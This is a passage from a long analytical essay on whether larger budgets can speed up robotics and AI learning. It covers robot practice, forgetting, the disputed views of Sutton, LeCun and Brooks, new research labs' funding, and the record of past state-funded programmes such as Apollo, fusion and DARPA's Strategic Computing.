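| 10 | 1 | 12 months |
| 100 | 2 | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 3 | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 4 | 3 months |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 2 months |

Each tenfold increase in copies lets them settle only one more choice a month. The first tenfold increase saves half a year, while going from 10,000 copies to a million saves one month.

A company could start new copies of the system every day and so get results every day, but each result would come from a version that was a month old. Language models learn poorly from stale experience. Khatri and colleagues got their best results when they let the data lag by up to eight updates, and with daily updates, month-old data would lag by about thirty. Older game-playing systems worked much better with stale data, so this may be a problem with present methods.

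A world model can replace some of the waiting with computing. Suppose a learner makes 30 choices inside a world model for each one it can check in reality. Each right choice gains one unit of progress, and each wrong one loses a unit. If the world model picks the better option 80% of the time, the learner gains an average of 18 units between checks. At 55%, it gains only 3. In practice the gains would be smaller, because a learner that searches hard for high predicted rewards tends to find situations where the model is wrong. Those errors are revealed only by real outcomes, which still take a month.

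Another way to avoid the delay is to reward something that appears sooner. Silver and Sutton's health assistant could learn from changes in heart rate within days instead of waiting years for an illness, but it would then improve heart rate whether or not that prevented the illness. They accept that some waiting is unavoidable, as when a new drug needs trials on people, and suggest that such delays may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself.

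### Robots that practise

Most household tasks give a result within minutes, so robots can learn from practice without long waits. Physical Intelligence describes a method for this in *π*0.6* (2025). The company starts with a robot model trained on broad data, lets it attempt a task, and has people correct it when it goes wrong. The system then estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and the company trains the model to favour them. In the company's own tests, the robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate.

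A household robot could become reliable enough if practice halved its failure rate several times rather than once. Suppose a robot fails 20% of the time and needs 100 examples of failure for each halving. The first halving takes 500 attempts, and the next three take 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 because failures become rarer. After 7,500 attempts the robot fails 1.25% of the time, which is just enough to cover its costs in the earlier kitchen example. At two minutes an attempt, this takes 250 robot-hours and about $6,000 in wages for an attendant. Any robotics company could afford that, so success depends on whether practice keeps halving the failure rate. Fixing the hardest failures probably takes more examples or a better robot hand.

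Practice has also worked for precise movements, which are very expensive to teach robots through demonstrations. Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in 2024 that robots succeeded almost every time at tasks such as inserting a memory module into a computer after one to two and a half hours of practice with occasional human corrections. But each robot practised only one task in one fixed setting. A company would have to repeat this for many tasks and homes, or show that what a robot learns in one task or home carries over to others.

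### Learning without forgetting

Continual learning means continuing to learn after deployment without losing what was learned before. Silver and Sutton's continuous stream of experience depends on it, but current models still forget. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Google's Gemma on the same maths problems, both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Copying worked-out solutions generally caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. After copying solutions from a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse at every kind of task the researchers tested outside maths.

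Companies can reduce forgetting by mixing old lessons in with new ones, but this takes more training. If a robot learns 100 skills one at a time and repeats every earlier skill whenever it adds a new one, it needs 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 lessons instead of 100. In software, a rich company can often pay fifty times as much for training, but with robots, the physical checks after each update are harder to speed up.

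Because Nie and colleagues store new skills outside the model, adding one can't erase another. Their robot also keeps a written record of failures and repairs, which GPT-6 Astra reads before it acts. This counts as experiential learning under Silver and Sutton's definition, which covers any way of adapting, including notes that a model reads. On a standard set of simulated tasks with changes to conditions such as the camera's position, the system succeeded 92.4% of the time. Nie and colleagues predict that new tasks will need less teaching as the robot gains usable experience, but they haven't tested this yet.

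Written records are easy to copy, so a lesson from one robot could reach a thousand others the same day. But the records can only guide movements that a robot's other software can already produce. If a robot can't judge how hard to grip a wet glass, it won't learn how just from a note that the last glass slipped.

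## If ideas are missing, can money buy them?

A robot that can't judge its grip may need more practice or a better hand. It may also need a way of learning that nobody has found yet, in which case spending more on current methods won't help. Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun and Rodney Brooks all think something is missing, but each names something different.

### What the sceptics think is missing

For Sutton, the missing idea is continual learning. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports a lecture in Singapore in which he said that most reinforcement learning algorithms still can't learn continually or learn how to learn. He expected language models to look one day like a "momentary fixation". He thought superintelligent agents, which would be far more capable than a robot that loads a dishwasher, would take several decades.

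Sutton's premise is that an intelligent system has to keep learning from its own experience. Results from 2026 partly support him, since Cheng and colleagues found that models still lose old skills when they learn new ones. But a robot company can work around this by collecting the experience of a thousand robots, retraining one model every month and sending the new version to all of them. The fleet then improves even though no single robot learns continually, but the company has to keep retraining and retesting the model. A useful kitchen robot may therefore not need continual learning, even if Sutton's superintelligence does.

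LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models at his own start-up, AMI Labs, and considers large language models a dead end. His premise is that language consists of a limited set of symbols that a model can predict fairly well, whereas much of what a camera records is unpredictable. The company says that generative models, which try to predict all of the data, don't work well on such recordings (Conffab, *AMI Labs*, 2026).

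LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the design behind RoboJEPA. It predicts an encoder's description of the next camera image, x′, from the current image, x, and an action, a. With f for the encoder and g for the predictor, training reduces the error

‖g(f(x), a) − f(x′)‖²

A video generator has to predict every leaf on a moving branch. A JEPA model can leave the leaves out of f and predict only the branch. (An encoder that gave the same numbers for every image would have no error at all, so training also has to block that shortcut.)

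So far, generating video has worked better for robots than this premise suggests. DreamZero, which predicts video, beat a leading robot model on RoboArena, while RoboJEPA usually failed to move objects to a new place. The two results come from different tests, so they don't show which design is better. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes papers from LeCun's circle that support the aim of JEPA but find current models brittle.

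LeCun's broader claim has held up better. In Seoul in October 2026, he accepted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, but pointed out that any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere (IT之家, *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*). Two frontier models beat specialised robot models in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, so training on language clearly has some use for a robot, but every system tested failed most of the time.

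The example of the teenage driver is not decisive. Waymo trained its driving models on about 447,000 hours of recordings, perhaps 9,000 times the 50 hours a learner spends at the wheel. But a 16-year-old has also spent more than 90,000 waking hours watching things move and bumping into them. If those hours count, Waymo used only about five times as much experience. The example shows that broad experience reduces the practice needed to learn a new skill. Both LeCun and the companies that train on a million hours of video are counting on this.

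Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, thinks the data used to train robots lacks touch. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. He describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match. He also argues that earlier successes with speech and images depended on decades of work on how to capture and prepare the data, and that nobody has done this work for touch. He thinks a million hours of video won't teach dexterity because video doesn't record touch, which matters most.

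Some results count against a strict version of this. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key using only cameras, and DYNA-2 learned to open a lockbox. Expert operators also completed every *RoboDojo* task by remote control, although operators often can't feel what a robot touches. No model in *RoboDojo* ever inserted the charger. But the operators had a lifetime of experience with touch, and a person may be able to see that a plug is about to jam because she has felt it happen. Touch may be very helpful for learning many tasks that can then be done without it. Researchers could test this by training the same robot on the same demonstrations with and without force readings.

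### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument that money will be enough also comes from Sutton. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computing power work best in the end. Researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while and then held back progress. In chess, a program that searched enormous numbers of positions beat the world champion in 1997, disappointing researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton named search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computing power.

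He attributed this mainly to the falling price of computing, so his argument can be used to estimate how much time extra spending saves. Suppose the price halves every two and a half years. A budget ten times larger then buys computing power that the original budget could buy only after 3.3 halvings, or about eight years. If the right method is already known and needs only computing power, the extra spending could bring a machine forward by about eight years. If nobody has found the right method, the extra computing power saves time only if it helps researchers find it.

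Sutton can hold both views because the essay is about what kind of method wins, and he doesn't think anyone has found the final one. Language models use huge amounts of computing power, but they also depend on human knowledge in the form of text. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. He therefore doesn't recommend scaling up today's models, though companies often cite his essay as a reason to do it.

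Finding a better method may not take much computing power. In 2017, the transformer's inventors trained the larger of their models on eight chips for three and a half days. That would cost about $2,000 at $3 per chip-hour, though they must have run many other experiments first. In 2025, Peter Barnett examined 36 innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated that researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight high-end chips.

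Finding out that a method is better can cost far more than inventing it. Suppose an old method's error falls as C^(−0.05) and a new one's as C^(−0.06), where C is training compute measured in multiples of a small experiment. In the small experiment, where C is 1, the two errors are equal. At larger C, the old method needs C^1.2 to match the new one, which is C^0.2 times as much compute. That factor is about 4 when C is a thousand and about 16 when C is a million. A laboratory that can afford only the small experiment sees no difference and may drop the idea.

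Large budgets may do little to produce ideas but a good deal to show which ones matter. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues retested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. When they included gains that grow with scale, the figure rose to nearly 7,000-fold, mostly from replacing an older design with the transformer. Robot builders are poorly placed to make such comparisons, because few of them have trained models large enough to reveal the differences.

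### Money for other approaches

Investors have started to fund people who think the mainstream approach is wrong. David Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised the company. Ineffable wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. So far it has little to show beyond its team. Kahn reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (2026) that four of its new leaders worked with Silver at DeepMind.

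AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times. It lists robotics, industrial control and healthcare among the intended uses of models that predict the results of actions. Co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building, and gave no product plans or timetable, according to a 2026 TechCrunch report relayed by the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

World Labs, founded by the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, has got further. It had raised $1.23 billion by February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs*. Its product Marble creates downloadable three-dimensional worlds where robots could practise. In September the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy the company for $8.2 billion in shares, according to CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet*. Those shares go to World Labs' owners rather than funding research. But the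 deal shows investors that they can make several times their money on an unproven approach before any robot works, which should make the next such company easier to fund.

General Intuition, which trains AI models on video games, has raised over $650 million in a year, according to ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille*. Its world model MIRA, developed with the French laboratory Kyutai, learned from 10,000 hours of the car-football game *Rocket League*. It simulates a four-player match at 20 frames a second and responds to each player's key presses. Game recordings can include the player's commands, which ordinary video lacks. But programmers wrote the game's physics, so even a model that learns them perfectly learns nothing about what they left out, such as how wet glass behaves.

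Smaller funding rounds include €267 million for Odyssey ML, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). iXBT's *Стартап Embo собрал $110 млн на создание «ИИ-мозга» для роботов* (2026) reports $110 million for Embo. The company plans to train a model on internet video, then in simulation, then on the experience of real robots.

Together these six companies have raised about $4.4 billion, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta combined spend on capital projects in about two days. Not all of the $4.4 billion pays for new ideas. Embo's plan resembles what NVIDIA and others already do, and General Intuition blames robots' slow progress mainly on a lack of data. Only Ineffable and AMI are clearly betting that the leading laboratories have chosen the wrong way for machines to learn.

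### Whether large budgets narrow the search

Even if money can pay for new ideas, too much of it in one place can make them harder to pursue. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new American PhDs in AI went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Joel Klinger and colleagues, in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), compared the topics of AI papers and found that companies' research was less varied than universities' and more concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power. They also found that the variety of the whole field had stopped growing. Their data end before the present boom, and a field may also narrow because one method works best.

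Higher prices can reduce other research even if nobody intends it. If salaries and chip rents double while a university group's grant stays the same, the group can afford only half as much staff time and computing. At λ = 0.5, its progress slows by 29%.

Hardware can favour one approach too. In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker called this the hardware lottery, because an idea may win by suiting the available chips rather than by being better. The basic method for training neural networks was well known in the 1980s but became dominant only after 2012, when researchers ran it on graphics chips made for games. Today's AI chips are built to multiply large tables of numbers, which is most of what a transformer does. A method that learns from one experience at a time, as Sutton wants, uses these chips inefficiently. Li gave a similar reason for joining AMD. Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei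 Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* quotes her as saying that AI is "hobbled in efficiency" without getting closer to the hardware.

There is also evidence on the other side. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, said fundamental research on continual learning was no longer possible at such a commercial company. He then left and founded Core Automation to pursue it. Kahn lists seven such "neolabs", most of which could hardly have raised money on this scale before the boom. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable will also run on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. The boom seems to narrow research inside the largest laboratories while funding more variety outside them.

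How the money is divided may matter more than the total. Suppose 95% of research spending goes to the main approach and 5% to all the others, with λ = 0.5 for each. Raising the others' share to 10% would shorten the wait for a discovery there by 29%, while lengthening the wait in the main approach by less than 3%. That would be a good trade if there is a reasonable chance that the missing idea lies outside the mainstream.

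### AI that finds better ways to learn

AI systems might also find the missing ideas themselves. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the fullest case that this would extend to physical work. It starts by assuming that AI will become able to do AI research about as well as people. Forethought thinks a shortage of data might delay this considerably, because there are few recordings of skills such as choosing a promising experiment.

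Its second premise is that such systems would then improve AI software faster and faster without needing many more chips. When AI does the research, effort S in the production function grows along with the software, A. Setting S equal to A gives a growth rate of δ·A^(λ + φ − 1), which rises over time only if r = λ/(1 − φ) is above 1. Forethought concedes that progress might be only half as fast with fixed training compute, which would halve r. An r of 1.5 would become 0.75, and progress would slow down. Gundlach and colleagues' results make this a serious problem, since most of the gains they found depended on scale. The same results support spending heavily on chips and count against an explosion without that spending.

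The third premise is that these AI researchers would find learning methods that need as little data as people do. Forethought estimates that today's language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many word-pieces as a person ever processes. People show that learning from less is possible. Forethought is unsure whether a model trained from scratch will ever need as little data as people do, but it sees other routes, such as models that learn on the job or generate their own practice material. It also expects a temporary setback, because present models understand the transformer from the millions of pages people have written about it, and nobody will have written about a method that an AI has just invented.

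A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that AI may need to learn from little data before it can lead research at all, because good judgement about a fast-moving field has to come from a few recent results. If so, Forethought's explosion can't produce that ability, and people would have to develop it first.

Fourth, Forethought argues that a learning method developed on computers would carry over to physical tasks. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but the method that trained it, AlphaZero, can learn both games. Transformers were first used for text and now also control robots. Humans evolved their ability to learn on the savanna, and they can use it to do string theory.

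These examples are not equally strong. Chess and Go both have exact rules and a clear result, so moving between them is a small step. The human case runs in the opposite direction, from physical skills to abstract ones. If Moravec was right, people may learn to handle objects quickly because they inherit much of the ability from evolution. The transformer is the best of the three. Its design carried over to robots, but they still need a great deal of data and don't learn as efficiently as people. Forethought replies that companies, unlike evolution, could test each new method on a few physical tasks and keep the methods that transfer.

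Its last premise is that the remaining data would then be quick to gather. If 1,000 people in each occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens, four months would yield about 300 years of experience per occupation. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 600,000 hours, which would cost $6 million to $30 million at the earlier prices for egocentric video. Covering 800 occupations would cost $5 billion to $24 billion, which the largest companies could easily afford. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, though it worries that firms may refuse to share what they know. Brooks's objection applies here too, because the cameras wouldn't record touch.

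A method that let robots learn from little data would also reduce the number of trials. In the earlier example of robot development, a method that needed only a hundredth of the trials would save as much time as using a hundred robots. It wouldn't shorten the repairs, though. Nor would it shorten the tests that prove a robot reliable, because they require the same number of successes however the robot learned.

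### How much AI speeds up research so far

Measurements of how AI affects programmers' speed are mixed and go out of date quickly. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. In February 2026 METR reported that returning participants seemed to take about 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. Many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit.

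Speeding up one step may also barely speed up the whole. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Forethought estimates that when AI contributes as much to research as people do, the two together might supply ten times as much thinking as people alone. If thinking accounts for half of progress and computing for the rest, software would improve about three times as fast (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2), and AI overall about twice as fast.

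The closest thing to a test of Forethought's argument is a 2025 *Nature* paper by Junhyuk Oh, who now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable, and his then-colleagues at DeepMind. It describes a program that searched for a better reinforcement learning rule by watching many simulated agents learn. On a standard set of Atari games, the rule it found beat the best rules people had designed, and it also did well on games that weren't used in the search. The search worked by running huge numbers of trials, so in this case computing power did produce a new learning method. Whether such a rule would also suit a robot is still an open question, but investigating it would be cheap. Trying 1,000 candidate rules for two hours each would take 20 robots 100 hours and cost about $50,000 in attendants' wages, though comparing rules for learning over months would take months.

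## What earlier well-funded programmes achieved

Governments have several times funded work towards a technical goal with a deadline, in some cases before anyone knew how to reach it. The table converts the costs to 2026 prices using the price index for the whole economy, so the figures are approximate.

| Programme | Cost at 2026 prices | Goal and promised date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $34bn | An atomic bomb, by about 1944 | First test in July 1945 |
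| Apollo, 1960–73 | $150bn | People on the Moon by the end of 1969 | Landing in July 1969 |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | $6bn | The human DNA sequence by 2005 | Finished in April 2003, with gaps |
| War on cancer, from 1971 | roughly $300bn so far | A cure by 1976, in campaigners' hopes | Death rate fell by a third after 1991 |
| US fusion plan of 1976 | $60bn planned | A demonstration power plant in 1998 | Congress never provided the money |
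| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | $0.9bn | Computers that reason and converse, in ten years | Fast logic machines with few users |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | $2.5bn | Machine intelligence for the military, in ten years | Some useful systems, no self-driving scout |
| Human Brain Project, 2013–23 | €0.8bn | A simulated human brain, in ten years | Brain atlas and research tools |

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 than the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost combined. Even general-purpose robotics companies raised more in the first eight months of 2026 than Apollo's average annual cost of about $11 billion.

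### Three goals met

When the Manhattan Project began, physicists already knew how an atomic bomb would release its energy. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split uranium atoms in 1938, and British calculations in 1941 suggested that about ten kilograms of the right kind of uranium would explode. But nobody had that much of it, so most of the work was industrial. About 84% of the money went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, the project cost $2.2 billion in the dollars of the time. The first estimate was about $148 million.

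The Army paid for both uranium and plutonium because nobody could be sure that either plant would deliver. In 1944 the scientists found that their plutonium would go off too early in the simplest bomb design, which fired one piece of fuel into another. The design still worked for uranium, but for plutonium they switched to crushing a ball of the metal with explosives. If the project had paid for only plutonium and only the first design, it would have had no bomb in 1945.

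President Kennedy set Apollo's goal in May 1961, three weeks after the first American had spent 15 minutes in space. Engineers understood rockets and could calculate the route to the Moon. They didn't know whether two spacecraft could meet in orbit or whether the lunar surface would hold a lander, but they could test each separately before risking a crew. Apollo cost $19.4 billion at the time, and nearly two thirds of that was spent on the Saturn V rockets and the spacecraft. NASA's orders for the guidance computer gave makers of the first integrated circuits an early market.

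The Human Genome Project started in 1990 with a method that Frederick Sanger had published in 1977. Reading one letter of DNA cost about $10, so reading all three billion would have cost $30 billion, ten times the planned budget. The project depended on sequencing getting cheaper, and by its end the price had fallen below 10 cents a letter. Laboratories in six countries divided the chromosomes among themselves and could check their progress by counting letters and errors. They left about 8% of the genome unread, and other scientists finished it in 2022. The project left medicine with cheaper sequencing, but the new treatments its supporters had predicted came much more slowly than the sequence.

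### The war on cancer

Cancer researchers started with much less knowledge. In 1969, campaigners ran newspaper advertisements telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer, and some hoped for a cure by the country's 200th birthday in 1976. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. The National Cancer Institute's budget rose from $233 million that year to $762 million in 1976, growing much faster than the whole NIH budget did when it later doubled.

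When the National Cancer Act passed in 1971, doctors could already cure some children with leukaemia by combining drugs, but nobody knew what turns a healthy cell into a cancerous one. Much of the early money went into a search for cancer-causing viruses, which account for only a minority of human cancers. The search still helped indirectly, because in 1976 scientists studying one such virus in chickens found that its cancer gene came from a normal gene in healthy cells. Much of modern cancer research builds on that finding. Imatinib, one of the first drugs aimed at a specific genetic fault, reached American patients in 2001, thirty years after the Act.

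The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, rose until 1991 and had fallen 34% by 2022. Less smoking explains much of the fall, so research funding can't account for all of it. The clearest medical success came in childhood leukaemia, where doctors already had a treatment that sometimes worked and could improve it trial by trial. About 90% of these children now survive at least five years.

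### Fusion and the budget that never came

A fusion reactor would join light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. It would have to hold plasma, an electrically charged gas, at about 100 million degrees. Physicists measure progress partly by n·τ, where n is the density of the plasma and τ (tau) is how long it keeps its energy. A power plant needs both n·τ and the temperature to be high enough.

*Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from ERDA, then the US energy research agency, estimated how soon fusion power might arrive at five levels of effort. At maximum effort, a demonstration power plant might run in about 1990. The reference plan, which the agency called aggressive, aimed for 1998, and a slower plan aimed for the early twenty-first century. At the lowest level, a practical fusion plant might never be built.

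The agency estimated a total of about $15 billion in 1978 dollars for a plant that could start between 1993 and 2005, depending on how quickly the money arrived. That is about $560 million a year over the 27 years to 2005, or $1 billion a year over the 15 years to 1993. Multiplying the annual budget by 1.8 would therefore have divided the wait by 1.8, which corresponds to a λ of 1 in the research production function. Taken literally, the estimate implies no duplicated work or adjustment costs. If the 2005 date was right and λ was 0.5, the bigger budget would have produced a plant in about 1998 instead of 1993.

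Congress adopted the goal in a 1980 law that called for $20 billion over 20 years. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, reports that the government never carried out the law. The energy crisis was ending, and fusion budgets fell through the 1980s and 1990s. By 1997 the magnetic fusion budget was $225 million, or roughly $110 million in 1978 dollars, a fifth of the average annual budget needed to meet the 2005 date. The United States built none of the major test machines planned to follow the one it started in the 1970s. Dean led the group that wrote the 1976 plan, so he has an interest in blaming the budget, but the figures support his account.

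We therefore can't tell from the missing power plant whether the full budget would have produced one. Dean acknowledges that plasma was much harder to contain than scientists had first hoped. By the mid-1990s, machines in the United States and Britain had produced over 10 million watts of fusion power, but only for seconds at a time.

Better-funded projects since then have also run late. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, will cost more than €20 billion. Its managers once planned to switch it on in 2016, and in 2024 they moved the start of research to 2034. The US National Ignition Facility, which fires lasers at fuel pellets and has had steady military funding, aimed by about 2010 to get more energy out of a pellet than its lasers put in. It succeeded in December 2022. These delays suggest that the 1976 dates were optimistic at any budget, though both projects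 got much further than fusion research had on small budgets. Private fusion companies now build on publicly funded plasma physics and magnets.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. They would use logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. Given the rules that every cup is breakable and that nobody should drop breakable things, a machine told that an object is a cup can conclude that nobody should drop it. Many processors would follow different lines of reasoning at once. Early plans included a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words.

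Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts investment in the project at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the number of young engineers at around 100. Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer* gives a little under ¥57 billion, or about $320 million, over a period two years longer. The dollar figures differ mainly because the first uses a rate of about 130 yen to the dollar and the second about 178.

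The engineers built working parallel machines and the software to run them. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised them for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both hardware and programs, and for the large gains in speed from parallel processing. But few customers wanted the machines, partly because ordinary processors were improving quickly. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the project should not be judged on commercial success because it was always meant as basic research for the international community.

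That defence of the engineering is fair, but it doesn't explain why fast logic produced so little intelligence. People had to write the rules, and nobody could write enough to cover ordinary language, let alone camera images. A tenfold budget would have bought faster reasoning from the same incomplete rules. The project did leave languages and techniques to researchers in concurrent logic programming, where many logic programs run at once. It also helped persuade the US Congress to fund an American rival.

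### DARPA's self-driving scout

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) set out a plan for machine intelligence that would cost about $600 million in its first five years. New chips would support new computers, which would run software for vision, speech and reasoning. Three military projects would demonstrate the technology: a battle-planning system for the Navy, an assistant for fighter pilots and the Autonomous Land Vehicle. The vehicle might scout up to 50 km across country, choosing its own route and driving at up to 60 km/h.

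The agency knew that it didn't have the computing power. It scaled up from laboratory experiments and estimated that the vehicle's vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers could run 30 to 40 million. The vehicle therefore needed 250 to 3,300 times more computing power, from computers that fit in about 15 cubic feet and used less than a kilowatt. If computing power doubled every two years, closing the gap would take 16 to 23 years, until between 1999 and 2007. Driverless vehicles first finished DARPA's desert race in 2005, which is within that range. The match may be partly luck, because sensors and software had also improved, but it suggests that the plan's date for the vehicle was well over a decade too early.

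DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the Autonomous Land Vehicle. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes its first demonstration in May 1985, when it followed about a kilometre of empty road at walking pace. It passed a harder test six months later. But shadows and changing light made it behave differently from one day to the next, and each new situation seemed to need its own vision program. The team spent months preparing for each demonstration. One program for avoiding obstacles worked on the demonstration road but not in a car park.

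By 1987 the vehicle was much better. That summer it drove itself across open country, avoiding gullies and bushes, and in a November demonstration it averaged 14 km/h on a road. The next day, DARPA officials and researchers met to review the project. DARPA soon ended the vehicle's development, and it cancelled the remaining work in April 1988. Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history of the programme, puts the cost of the vehicle's first phase at over $13 million. The Army, the intended customer, had shown little interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white.

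Roland blames the demonstrations for much of the failure. Martin Marietta's engineers couldn't risk a public breakdown, so they used proven parts and ignored most of the new research DARPA was funding elsewhere. The programme also lost money in the budget cuts of 1986 and 1987 and kept losing its managers. Better management might have improved the vehicle, but it couldn't have increased the computing power several hundredfold.

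Carnegie Mellon University had a smaller vehicle in the same programme, Navlab, which at first drove at 10 centimetres a second. A successor from the early 1990s reached 62 miles an hour on the highway using neural networks, which Strategic Computing had discounted. A later Navlab ran on an ordinary laptop that the programme had not funded. Carnegie Mellon won DARPA's city driving contest in 2007, so the researchers and their experience outlasted the vehicle that DARPA cancelled.

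The two other military projects are a useful comparison because they had the same sponsor in the same years. The Navy's planning system cut some tasks from 15 hours to 90 minutes and was in use within five years. The pilot's assistant handled a simulated flight well in 1988, but it took 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flying and was never installed in a fighter. The speech recognition work met or exceeded its targets. Roland repeats a claim that one logistics program saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything DARPA had spent on AI during Strategic Computing.

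Naval officers could explain how they plan, and programmers could turn much of that into rules, but nobody could explain how to recognise a road in the shade. This difference probably mattered more than money. But the Navy also wanted its system and worked closely on it, while the Army ignored the vehicle, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the researchers knew.

### The Human Brain Project

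The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2009 that scientists could build a detailed model of the human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union made his proposal one of its two flagship research projects, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The project received about €600 million over its ten years.

Scientists knew how individual neurons fire, but not how 86 billion of them produce thought. They had mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986 and still couldn't predict its behaviour from the map. In 2014 several hundred neuroscientists threatened to boycott the Human Brain Project over its narrow aims and its management. A review committee largely agreed with them, and the project turned from simulating a brain to building shared tools.

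The Human Brain Project gave researchers a detailed atlas of the brain, an online research service called EBRAINS and two experimental computers that imitate networks of neurons. Doctors have tested models of individual patients' brains to help plan epilepsy surgery. None of this is a simulated brain, and it isn't clear what result would have counted as one, because a simulation can contain every known detail of a brain and still do nothing that a brain does.

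### Neural networks wait for chips

By contrast, researchers had the main idea behind neural networks by 1986, but nobody ran a large programme to develop it. That year David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way of working out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error. Yann LeCun was using it to read handwritten digits by 1989, but most computer vision researchers preferred other methods for the next two decades.

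In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a much larger network of the same kind, AlexNet, on 1.2 million labelled photographs. It misidentified 15% of test images, compared with 26% for the best rival. The photographs came from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's group had built by gathering images from the internet and paying online workers to label them. Training took less than a week on two graphics cards. Gamers had paid for most of the development of these chips, so spending unrelated to AI supplied the computing power that the old idea had lacked.

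In the 1980s, DARPA could have afforded a good part of the computing needed to train AlexNet, but it had no reason to think that this was the right thing to buy. The training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A Cray X-MP, a leading supercomputer of 1986, could do at most 800 million a second and cost about $15 million. Twenty of them running at full speed for a year would have been enough, and would have cost $300 million, half the budget of Strategic Computing's five-year plan. The researchers would also have needed money for failed experiments and a million photographs in digital form, which hardly anyone had.

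This is the best precedent for the hope that data centres built for language models will also speed up the development of robots. It also shows how long the wait can be, since the chips arrived about 25 years after the idea and the market for games determined when.

### The usual explanation

A common explanation for this record is that funding succeeds when scientists know the basic principle, can measure progress and can divide the work. The table shows whether each programme met those conditions, with Strategic Computing's vehicle and naval planner listed separately.

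| Programme | Principle known at the start | Progress measurable | Work divisible | Goal met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Genome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naval planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cancer | No | Yes, slowly | Yes | In part |
| Fusion | In part | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fifth Generation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
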